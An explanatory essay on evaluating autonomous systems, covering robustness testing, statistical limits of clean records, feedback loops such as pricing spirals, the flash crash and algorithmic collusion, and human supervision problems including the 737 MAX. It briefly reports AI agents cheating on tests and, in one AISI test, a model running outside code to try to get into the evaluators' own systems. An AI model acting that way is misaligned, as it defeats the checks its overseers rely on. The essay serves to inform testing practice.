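A developer who shows a robot crossing a busy square has usually chosen the square, the hour and the weather. Simulation and prototyping tools have become so good that engineers can demonstrate almost anything under ideal enough conditions. Real conditions are far from ideal, so the product needs robustness that the demonstration did not require. In *The Risks of Autonomy* (2016), Woods named this problem "Doyle's Catch", after an observation by Alderson and Doyle.

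The demonstration may be honest, but it is weak evidence because a brittle system would probably have passed too. Suppose a robust robot completes the demonstration route 99% of the time and a brittle one 97% of the time. A successful run then multiplies the odds that the robot is robust by only 99/97, or about 1.02. If the robust robot succeeds 90% of the time on a wet market day and the brittle one 30%, a success there triples the odds. These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies to any test, so before watching one, a buyer should ask how likely a bad product would be to pass it.

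Doyle's Catch also explains why a project can seem nearly finished for years. The prototype already performs the function, but engineers still have to make it work when a sensor is dirty, the map is old or two things go wrong at once. Alderson and Doyle think most of the complexity in advanced technology exists to provide this robustness. If so, a prototype that does the whole job under ideal conditions may contain only a small part of the finished product.

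### Disturbing the assumptions

A tester can find out how robust a system is by listing the assumptions it depends on, asking how the system would detect that each one is false, and then making them false on purpose. Part of the list for the invented delivery robot might look like this.

| Assumption | How the robot would detect that it is false | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| The pavement matches the map | The camera image differs from the map | Put a builder's skip on the pavement |
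| The wheels grip | The wheels turn faster than the scenery moves | Spread wet leaves on a slope |
| The satellite position is accurate | The position disagrees with the cameras | Feed the software positions that are ten metres off |
| A remote operator answers within 30 seconds | A timer runs out | Leave the calls unanswered |
| The parcel is on board | No method | Take the parcel out halfway |

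A row with no method of detection deserves attention first, because the robot will carry on even when the assumption is false. Here it would complete its trip, report a delivery and return with an empty box. A weight sensor would help it detect the problem.

Koopman recommends a "doer/checker" design, in which one program chooses actions and a simpler one blocks any outside a safe range. Engineers can verify the simpler program by traditional methods. But he considers perception a uniquely difficult problem, and a checker that relies on the same faulty perception of the street as the main program will allow the resulting mistake. The second column of the table should therefore name a source of information that would not fail along with the first.

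The tester then disturbs the assumptions one at a time, ideally increasing each disturbance in steps and continuing past the conditions in the claim. Suppose robot A delivers 96 of 100 orders when its position is two metres off, 90 when it is four metres off and 81 when it is six metres off. Robot B delivers 96, 95 and 30 at the same distances. A test that stopped at four metres would favour B, although B is brittle, meaning that its performance collapses once events pass the limits it was built for. The tester should also record what happened on the failed trips, since a robot that stops and calls for help causes less trouble than one that keeps going.

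The next step is to test combinations of problems, because their effects don't simply add up. Suppose that the robot normally completes 96 of 100 deliveries, and that wrong positions alone reduce this by 5 and slow operators alone by 3. If the effects added up, the robot would complete 88 deliveries with both problems. It completes only 52, because it relies on the operators to correct wrong positions.

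Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. According to Woods's summary, they found that one automated system can compensate for another's faulty behaviour and bring the aircraft into a state that is even harder to recover from. They also found hidden connections that can make supposedly separate backups fail together.

Nobody can try every combination, because a list of 20 assumptions has 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all. IDA, a nonprofit institute that does research for the US government, considers it impossible to test even a representative sample of the states an autonomous system can be in. A tester can still test each disturbance on its own and then choose pairs in which one part backs up the other or both depend on the same sensor, network or power supply.

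The scale of a disturbance also matters. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman calls stopping at one dead traffic light "table stakes" for a robotaxi and asks what happens if all the lights go out. If 98% of 1,000 cars handle the outage correctly, the other 20 need rescuing at the same time, possibly by operators who have also lost power.

One way to test an AI agent is to give it a task that it cannot complete by permitted means. AISI did this by accident when it set up a cybersecurity test wrongly and made it impossible to solve. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. Palisade did the same thing deliberately with an unwinnable chess game. A company can include a few impossible tasks in its own trial, in a sealed-off environment,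 and see whether the agent reports that it is stuck.

### What a clean record proves

Some failures are too rare to show up in a trial of this kind. A system that completes *n* trials without failing may still have a true failure rate above zero, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on that rate.

If the chance of failure in each trial is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through all *n* of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

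$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small *p*, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 faultless deliveries, a shop can estimate that the failure rate is below about 3%, and after 1,000, below 0.3%. An agent that has done 200 tasks without deleting anything important might still delete something important in 1.5% of tasks. For a company that runs 10,000 tasks a month, that would be 150 such deletions a month.

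Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, or 0.0000000109 per mile. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, its maker would need

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-0.95)}{\ln(1-0.0000000109)} \approx \frac{3.0}{0.0000000109} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

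without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so this would take about 12.5 years. One death during the test raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles.

This is the most favourable case, and other questions need far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, showing this with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles. They point out that failures become rarer as the cars improve, which makes them harder to measure. More frequent events need less driving. Showing that the cars match the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles takes only 3.9 million miles without an injury.

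*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, includes the reasonable objection that nobody has to test with only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 625 million miles annually and reach 275 million in just over five months. Fleets have grown since 2016, and Waymo's robotaxis have driven enough for researchers to compare injury rates. A larger fleet covers the required miles sooner but doesn't reduce the number required. A fleet of 100,000 also means that the public does the testing, because no maker has that many cars to drive privately.

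The rule assumes that trials are independent. Human drivers react to a power cut in different ways, but Koopman points out that computer drivers lose this independence. A thousand cars with the same software at the same unlit junction therefore provide much less information than a thousand separate trials. Similarly, a million miles in the Arizona sun provide hardly any information about driving in snow. The rule also assumes that somebody would notice a failure, which is doubtful when an agent can delete a colleague's file and finish without mentioning it.

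### What a software update does to the count

The clean record is evidence only about the version that produced it, so if an update changes how the car drives, *n* strictly speaking goes back to zero.

If the maker of the 100-car fleet releases new driving software every two weeks, each version covers about 840,000 miles. Even with no deaths, the 95% limit for one version is about 356 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 300 times the human rate. The fleet of 100,000 cars would cover only 24 million miles per version, which gives a limit about 11 times the human rate. The cars may be much safer than these limits, but a record without deaths over so few miles can't show that they are.

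Restarting the count of miles driven after every software update is too strict if the update changes only the colour of a menu. The maker can keep the old miles if it has good reason to think that the new version drives at least as well. To check this, it can run the new software on recordings of earlier trips, repeat the disturbances that made previous versions fail, and examine every case where the two versions would act differently. Any figure based on the combined miles then also depends on the argument that the new version is at least as good, so the maker should publish that argument with the miles.

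Safety-critical systems have even stricter targets. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Joseph Sifakis (2026) mentions failure rates of about one in 100 million hours. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this through testing alone would take 300 million hours of operation without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single machine. Engineers who meet such targets rely on knowing how the system works, and Sifakis argues that AI components, which are opaque and learn from data, do not currently allow engineers to guarantee such low failure rates.

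### Whether better systems close the gap

Many people expect, with good reason, that these problems will fade as developers collect more data and build more capable models. Every damp or frozen road that engineers add to the training data leaves fewer conditions that are new to the system, and a more capable model may respond sensibly even to those. Progress on fixed tests has been very fast. On the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to the 41.3% that Anthropic reported in November 2026.

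Cheating has also fallen between some versions. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. It is less clear that greater capability caused such improvements. In July 2026, AISI found that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, with no clear trend as models became more capable. It concluded that training methods, including training meant to make models behave as intended, matter a great deal. Developers can therefore reduce cheating by working on it, but buyers cannot assume that a more capable model will cheat less.

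Sifakis doubts the reliance on more data and computing power, calling it a "technically unfounded gamble". He cites the failed forecasts of fully autonomous cars by 2020, and says that agents can book a table or summarise a document but remain unreliable in the physical world. Agents can already do more than he lists, given the freelance projects. His point about reliability is stronger, because a system with a high average score can still fail thousands of times more often than is acceptable in safety-critical use.

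Woods's objection holds even if the models improve as fast as their makers hope. People give more authority to more capable machines, so each mistake has larger consequences. AISI likewise expects the harm from cheating to grow even if models cheat no more often, since a more capable model may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect.

A system can improve at every task and still fail more often overall. This could happen if a company replaced an agent with a better one and then trusted it with harder work.

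| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on easy tasks | 10% | 4% |
| Failure rate on hard tasks | 40% | 20% |
| Share of hard tasks in its work | 10% | 70% |
| Overall failure rate | 13% | 15.2% |

The developer can show that failures have at least halved, although the company's staff can show that they now have more to clear up. The new agent may still be good value, since it does much more hard work than the old one. But if the sales department promised fewer failures, the company has to explain why its staff's experience doesn't match that promise.

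To tell the two effects apart, the company needs to measure each version's failure rate both on a fixed mix of tasks, including the disturbed ones, and on the work that people actually assign. For the assigned work, it also needs to record how hard each task was, what the agent had permission to do and how closely anyone checked. If both rates fall, improved capability is closing the gap. If the rate on the fixed tasks falls while the rate on assigned work stays level or rises, and harder tasks account for the difference, users are responding to the improvement by assigning more ambitious work. If the rate on assigned work rises even among tasks of the same difficulty, something else is the cause, perhaps conditions that the fixed tests do not cover.

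Agents can look up published answers to the fixed tests, as Cursor's audit suggests. Fresh tasks of similar difficulty avoid this, though people can disagree about which tasks are similarly difficult.

The evidence suggests that more data and more capable models usually improve performance on a fixed job. The people who use them may then take on enough extra risk to cancel the gain, but this depends on the workplace and can't be measured with a benchmark. The company has to start its log before the upgrade, because afterwards few people will remember which tasks they used to keep away from the old agent.

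## Allowing for surroundings that respond to the system

Customers, competitors and other companies' software change what they do once a system is running, whereas a builder's skip that a tester puts on the pavement stays where it is. These changes can lead to bad results even when every machine involved does what its makers intended.

### A book about flies for $23.7 million

In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new ones cost $1,730,045.91. As Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, he kept reloading the page and worked out what the two sellers' programs were doing. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589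 times profnath's new one. A full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

A price that rises 27% a day doubles about every three days. At that rate, a book that starts at $100 would cost about $530 after a week and $125,000 after thirty days. The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed, falling to $134.97.

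Both rules make sense on their own. Profnath probably wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, so it had to charge enough to buy profnath's copy and resell it. If either seller had tested its program against a rival who kept the price at $100, the test would have revealed no problem. Profnath's program would have set its price at $99.83, bordeebook's at $127.06, and neither price would have changed again.

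Prices rise without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and fall if it is below 1. If bordeebook had multiplied by 1.001 instead, both prices would have fallen by about 2% a month. Neither seller could have calculated this in advance without knowing the other's rule.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The booksellers' mistake did little damage because hardly anyone buys a textbook for a million dollars. In a stock market, other programs may trade at absurd prices before a person has time to check them.

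On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell by another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. It traces the crash to a mutual fund company that set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling shares. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Traders were already nervous about Greek debt, and standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

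The company used a program designed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume served as a rough guide to how much the market could absorb. To use invented figures, if traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth and the volume doubles, the program sells 18,000, even though no new investor has arrived to buy them.

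Something similar happened that afternoon. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade rapidly and never hold much for long, bought some of the first contracts the sell program sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they resold about 2,000 of them, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts overall. The sell program reacted to the higher volume by selling faster. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. By then the standing offers to buy had fallen below 1% of their morning level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon afterwards.

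The sell program worked as configured, unlike the software that the trading firm Knight Capital installed incorrectly two years later. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes afterwards, while prices were rising. The market absorbed this faster selling once buyers had returned, so the amount for sale cannot explain the crash on its own. On an earlier occasion, the same company took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using a combination of manual trading and programs that accounted for price and time.

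Another sensible precaution spread the trouble to individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a sudden price movement so that staff could check the cause. Each pause protected the firm that used it but also removed a potential buyer from the market. With many firms pausing at once, some sell orders could be matched only with placeholder quotes, which market makers post far from the real price because they have to quote something. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

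### How much the fast traders contributed

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined the E-Mini transactions of more than 15,000 accounts on 6 May and the three days before, and classified 16 of them as high-frequency traders. In the official account, these traders helped to drive the price down by selling aggressively and by inflating the volume that the sell program reacted to. But Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in the relation between these traders' holdings and prices as the market fell. The traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Slides from an earlier stage of the research, also titled *The Flash Crash*, state that high-frequency traders "did not cause" the crash.

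The two accounts overlap more than this suggests. The regulators based part of theirs on an early version of the same research, and both report that the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause. They differ mainly in their conclusions. A trader who always sells after accumulating a few thousand contracts does little harm when there are plenty of buyers, but can push the price down when there are hardly any. Unchanged behaviour is therefore good evidence that the fast traders did not start the crash, but weak evidence that they did not make it worse.

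The statistical test also covers about 13 and a half minutes of falling prices. The most frantic trading took up less than 2% of that time, so the test might not detect a change confined to those seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish causes. Even the sell program's role is disputed. They mention that Nanex, a market data company, argues that the program never placed orders for immediate sale, while another study found that half its orders were of that kind.

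### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Merton's self-defeating prediction has a modern counterpart in machine learning. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. Developers usually notice only that the data have changed, and retrain the model on newer data. Retraining works if the outcome responds weakly enough to the prediction.

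Suppose a shop forecasts each day's robot deliveries and sends out robots accordingly. More robots mean shorter waits, which attract more orders. The shop gets *a* orders in any case and *e* more for every delivery it forecasts. It then uses each day's result as the next forecast:

$$\text{next forecast} = a + e \times \text{current forecast}$$

With *a* = 10 and a first forecast of zero, the forecasts develop as follows.

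| Round | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 33.1 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 46.4 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 61.1 |

A forecast *f* that reproduces itself must satisfy *f* = *a* + *ef*, so *f* = *a*/(1 − *e*). With *a* = 10 and *e* = 0.5, this gives 20, and each new forecast halves the remaining distance to 20. With *e* = 1.1, each increase is 10% larger than the last, and the forecasts grow until the shop runs out of robots or customers.

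The effect can also go the other way, as when drivers crowd a side street because a navigation app shows it as clear. Here *e* is negative, since a lower forecast produces a longer journey. The forecasts then alternate between too high and too low. They settle if *e* is between −1 and 0, but the swings get wider if it is below −1.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. For a suitably smooth measure of error, retraining settles on a single stable model if

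$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where *ε* limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, *γ* is the minimum curvature of the error measure, and *β* limits how quickly its slope can change. The shop's rule is a special case. If the shop chooses the forecast that minimises the squared error, *γ* and *β* both equal 2, so the right-hand side is 1. Since *ε* is then the size of *e* without its sign, the condition says that *e* must lie between −1 and 1. When the general condition fails, retraining may never settle, though in some problems it still does.

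Retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone, as *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves. For example, when *a* = 42 and *e* = −1.1, the stable forecast is 20. Starting from 10, a forecaster who uses only the latest result gets 31, 7.9, 33.3 and 5.4, moving further from 20 each time. One who averages the last two results from the third forecast onwards gets 10, 31, 19.5, 14.3, 23.5 and 21.3, and gradually approaches 20. The same averaging does not stabilise the forecasts of the shop with *e* = 1.1, but only slows their growth.

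### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A stable forecast can be accurate because it helps cause the outcome it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges customers more interest if it thinks they may default, which makes default more likely. Suppose 5% of a group would default at the normal interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises their interest enough to add half a point to the default rate. The forecast settles at 10%, because 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. It is then exactly right, and the gap between claimed and observed accuracy is zero, even though half of the defaults happen because of the forecast.

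Checking the forecast against the outcomes will never reveal this. The bank would have to charge some similar customers the normal rate and compare how many default. It might also find that customers have learned what the model looks at. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, mentions people who change their payment patterns to get a better score, which weakens the correlations the model relied on.

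*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) calls the strength of the feedback "generally unknown" and offers a way to estimate it. A company can get a rough figure by varying its forecast on purpose. If the delivery shop prepares for 20 orders on some randomly chosen days and 24 on others, and receives an average of 20 and 22 respectively, then *e* is about 2/4, or 0.5. A few robots will sit idle during the test, but the shop will find out early if *e* is anywhere near 1.

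### Pricing programs that learn

The booksellers chose their own multipliers and could have read them, but a learning program may arrive at a rule that nobody wrote down. This resembles reward hacking, except that the strategy works only because other programs respond to it.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning. Each one tried out prices, estimated how much profit each price would eventually bring in each situation, and updated its estimates after every round. The programs could see past prices but could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

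The pricing programs consistently learned to charge more than competitive prices. On a scale where 0% is the profit under normal competition and 100% is what the sellers could earn by acting as a single monopolist, average profits in the main experiments with two sellers were between about 70% and 90%. To test whether the programs had simply failed to learn how to compete, the researchers forced one to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price. This retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable, which is how human cartels deter their members from cutting prices.

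The result held when the researchers varied the sellers' costs, the demand, the number of sellers and the amount of uncertainty. The strongest objection is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price an hour, even 100,000 rounds take more than eleven years. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then meet rivals who behave differently from the simulated ones. Real markets also have new entrants, changing products and managers who intervene. The experiment shows that such programs can learn to collude without instructions, but it gives little evidence of how often they do so in shops.

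Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden signs of software use, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Successful stations might be more likely to buy software, which would distort a simple comparison, so the researchers used adoption across the rest of each station's brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt.

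The margin is the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays for it. Adopting a pricing program raised margins by 9% on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted a program, and rose by 28% if both did. The rise began only about a year after both had adopted, which would fit programs that slowly learn to avoid a price war.

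If the software had only helped stations understand their customers, stations without competitors should have gained too, so the pattern is good evidence that competition weakened. How it weakened is less clear, because the researchers inferred adoption from prices and could not inspect the programs, and a brand that buys software may change other things at the same time. The programs might also have followed simple rules that make price cuts pointless, such as matching every cut within minutes, without learning strategies like those in the simulation. Drivers pay the higher price either way, but a regulator who wants to prevent it needs to know which explanation is right.

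### Why a small trial can miss all this

When two German stations were neighbours, the software affected their margins only once both had it. An owner who tried it before the neighbour did would have found no effect on the station's margin, and could have reported in good faith that the software was harmless to competition.

A trial can also find a benefit that later disappears. Suppose 1,000 drivers leave a concert. The main road takes 30 minutes, however many drivers use it. A side street takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 25 cars.

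| Drivers the app sends down the side street | Time on the side street | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.8 minutes | 19.2 minutes |
| 250 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 500 | 30 minutes | None |
| 1,000 | 50 minutes | Minus 20 minutes |

A trial with 20 drivers will correctly measure a saving of 19 minutes. Repeating it every week for a year would make the figure more precise but no more useful for predicting what happens when everyone has the app. The usual sample-size calculations do not help either, because they assume that one driver's result does not depend on how many others receive the same advice.

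In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study this problem mathematically. They consider predictions that affect an app's existing users, all its potential users, or both. In the worst case, existing users respond in ways that confirm the predictions, while the wider population responds in ways that refute them. The results are limits on how wrong a forecaster can be. They do not show that the worst case is common, but they explain why a good fit among early users may be weak evidence of a good fit among later ones.

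To detect such effects, a company has to vary how many people use the system in the same place. It could switch on the app's advice for everyone on some randomly chosen concert nights and for nobody on others, then compare the average journey time of all drivers. Comparing users with non-users on the same night would be misleading, because the users also change the traffic for the non-users.

### Looking for responses before release

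The company can start by listing who would gain from responding to the system. For the hypothetical delivery robot, the list might include these entries.

| Who responds | Possible gain | Possible response | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | A clear path | Step in front of robots because they always stop | Trip times at busy hours |
| Customers | Cheaper, quicker delivery | Order more often | Orders per household |
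| Bicycle couriers | Better pay elsewhere | Leave the area, so nobody delivers in the rain | Couriers available on wet days |
| A rival robot company | Right of way | Program its robots to push ahead where others wait | Delays at narrow points |

The next step is to test several copies together. A robot that waits for oncoming traffic will pass every test on its own, but two of them may wait for each other in a narrow passage until someone moves them. Testers can begin with two copies, add more, and then include machines that follow a rule a rival might plausibly use. An afternoon spent running the booksellers' two pricing programs against each other in a spreadsheet would have revealed the problem.

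Learning programs have to train together for a long time before such a test is informative. The tester can then force one program to cut its price for a round, as Calvano and colleagues did. If the others cut their prices in response and all of them later return to the old high price, the company has a problem even if no individual program looks faulty.

FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* describes a proposal, made after the flash crash, that would have required algorithmic trading firms to show that they had carefully evaluated how their programs would behave in volatile markets. Such a test is useful only if the simulated market responds to the program's orders. A firm that replays recorded prices from a bad day will miss the effect of its own orders, because the recorded prices stay the same however much the program sells.

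After release, the company needs to measure the whole market or network as well as its own product. On 6 May 2010 the sell program targeted a share of trading volume, and a display showing only that share would have given its owner no warning. The standing offers to buy would have been more informative. However, individual companies often cannot see the whole market. German petrol stations have to report their price changes to a public authority, and without those data Assad and colleagues could not have compared thousands of stations. In a market without such a record, sellers and customers may be unable to tell that prices have risen everywhere for the same reason.

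### Responses that nobody listed

Any such list will be incomplete. Paz argues that no one can list people's responses in advance, and that a rule aimed at one harm often moves that harm somewhere less visible. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in power grids and other critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) add that small disruptions can spread through connected systems, and that some risks can be neither prepared for nor prevented. On this view, working through the list may only make a company overconfident.

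The objection is right that a list can't be complete, but an incomplete list can still be useful. Paz himself recommends mapping the people involved, their incentives and the feedback between them, and using simulations to discover unexpected consequences. He does not expect the map to predict everything, and he wants people to revise it as they learn. The cases also differ in how much foresight they required. To find the spiral, a bookseller needed to list only the possibility that another seller may also set prices automatically. A petrol company could hardly have predicted the strategy two programs would arrive at, but it could have decided to watch the margins where both stations used software.

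Limits on what a system may do also protect against responses nobody anticipated. If bordeebook had required a person to approve any textbook price above $1,000, a spiral that started at $100 would have stopped after about ten days, whatever rule the rival was using. The seller would occasionally have had to approve the price of a book that really was worth that much.

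## Deciding what people must see and be able to do

Makers of autonomous systems often promise that a person will supervise the system, but less often check whether anyone could do so with the information, practice and time provided. For example, a rule that a person must approve any textbook price above $1,000 works only if that person knows roughly what the book is worth and reviews the price before somebody buys it.

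### The tasks that automation leaves behind

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied this problem in factories and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she explains that designers who consider operators unreliable try to replace them, but still leave them the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operator usually has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong, and both jobs are harder than they look.

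Experiments on vigilance show that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a screen for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also can't check every decision of a computer that works faster and from more data. Human judgement is a poor check on the computer's decisions if the company bought the computer because that judgement was not good enough.

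Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings an industrial process smoothly to a new level, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. After years of watching a screen, the expert may have become a beginner again, and has to take over when the process is behaving strangely. Operators who controlled a plant by hand often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

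Air France flight 447 shows how these difficulties can combine. In 2009 its automatic flight system detected faulty airspeed readings and soon handed control to the crew, who stalled the aircraft over the Atlantic. The accident report, which *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* quotes, lists a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude as a contributing cause.

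Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little practice at work. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day were benefiting from the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would lack those skills. A company could therefore run such a plant well for years before the loss of skill became visible.

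### The substitution myth

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that automation transforms people's work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They therefore reject the lists of what people do better and what machines do better that engineers once used to divide up tasks. Such lists assume that a machine can take over part of a person's work and leave the rest unchanged, an idea called the substitution myth.

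Four of the myths in Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems*”, published in 2013, concern what buyers can expect:

- An autonomous system is autonomous everywhere. Even a thermostat runs itself in a living room, but it would not do so in Antarctica.
- Full autonomy makes collaboration with people unnecessary. A colleague who does every task alone but can't coordinate with anyone else is a nuisance on a busy team.
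- Machines simply replace or multiply human effort. A household robot leaves its owner with the new work of setting goals, watching progress and correcting mistakes.
- Full autonomy is always desirable. The time it saves often goes into doing more work, or doing it faster.

The last point rests on what David Woods and Erik Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems, which holds that people use any improvement to raise the pace of work until the system is at full capacity again. Suppose each of a shop's delivery robots needs four minutes of remote help per hour. An operator with five robots is busy for 20 minutes an hour, so the manager adds ten more. The operator now has no slack, and whenever two robots get stuck at the same time, one has to wait.

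Bradshaw and colleagues accept that minimising human involvement makes sense for some jobs, such as certain kinds of manufacturing. Part of their case is now dated, because they expected machines to keep reasoning about only a narrow range of things, and AI agents now handle many kinds of work. But a more capable agent still changes the job of the person who assigns its tasks and answers for the result.

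### Automation surprises

In a 1997 handbook chapter, Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings discussed "automation surprises", in which operators do not understand what the automation is doing, why, or what it will do next. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes how these surprises develop on aircraft. First, the automation's settings come to differ from what the crew believes they are. A pilot may enter a value in the wrong mode, or the system may change mode by itself because of a sensor reading. The aircraft then does something the crew did not expect, such as flying past the point where it should have started to descend.

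Crews generally discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays that show the automation's settings, so by then they have lost some of the time available for recovery. Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the crew does not fully understand the system, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

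Most surprises end harmlessly because experienced crews notice and correct them. In what Woods and Sarter call a "going sour" accident, a series of small misunderstandings turns a minor event into a serious one. People also have more information to handle when something goes wrong, so a clumsy interface takes the most attention when the crew is busiest.

When Woods and Sarter told designers about such cases, some replied that the system had "performed as designed". That can be true, but it is no defence of a design that depends on the crew noticing something the displays hardly show.

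### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX so that the aircraft would handle like the previous generation of 737s. The angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air is called the angle of attack, and the wing stalls if this angle grows too large. When the angle was high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

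*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024, Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making) analyses what made this function dangerous. MCAS read the angle from only one sensor. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could make it misbehave, but the company dismissed the concern. The warning for disagreement between the aircraft's two sensors did not work on 80% of the MAX fleet. Boeing knew this, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, learned of it only after the first accident.

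Given a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down for up to 10 seconds, pause for 5 and start again, for as long as the reading stayed high. A crew that needed 40 seconds to work out what was happening could face three pushes in that time. MCAS also moved the stabiliser faster than pilots could with their own electric trim switches. Before the first accident, pilots did not know MCAS existed, because neither their manuals nor their training described it by name.

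On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down because the sensor showed a dangerously high angle of attack when the real angle was normal. The crew faced several warnings at once while the nose kept going down, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor. They also criticised the reliance on one sensor, the missing information in the manuals, and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. The day before the crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the electric trim. Their written report left out this step, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew about it.

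Boeing then told pilots to switch off the electric trim and move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail made the hand wheel ineffective. When the crew switched the electric trim back on, MCAS also came back on and pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

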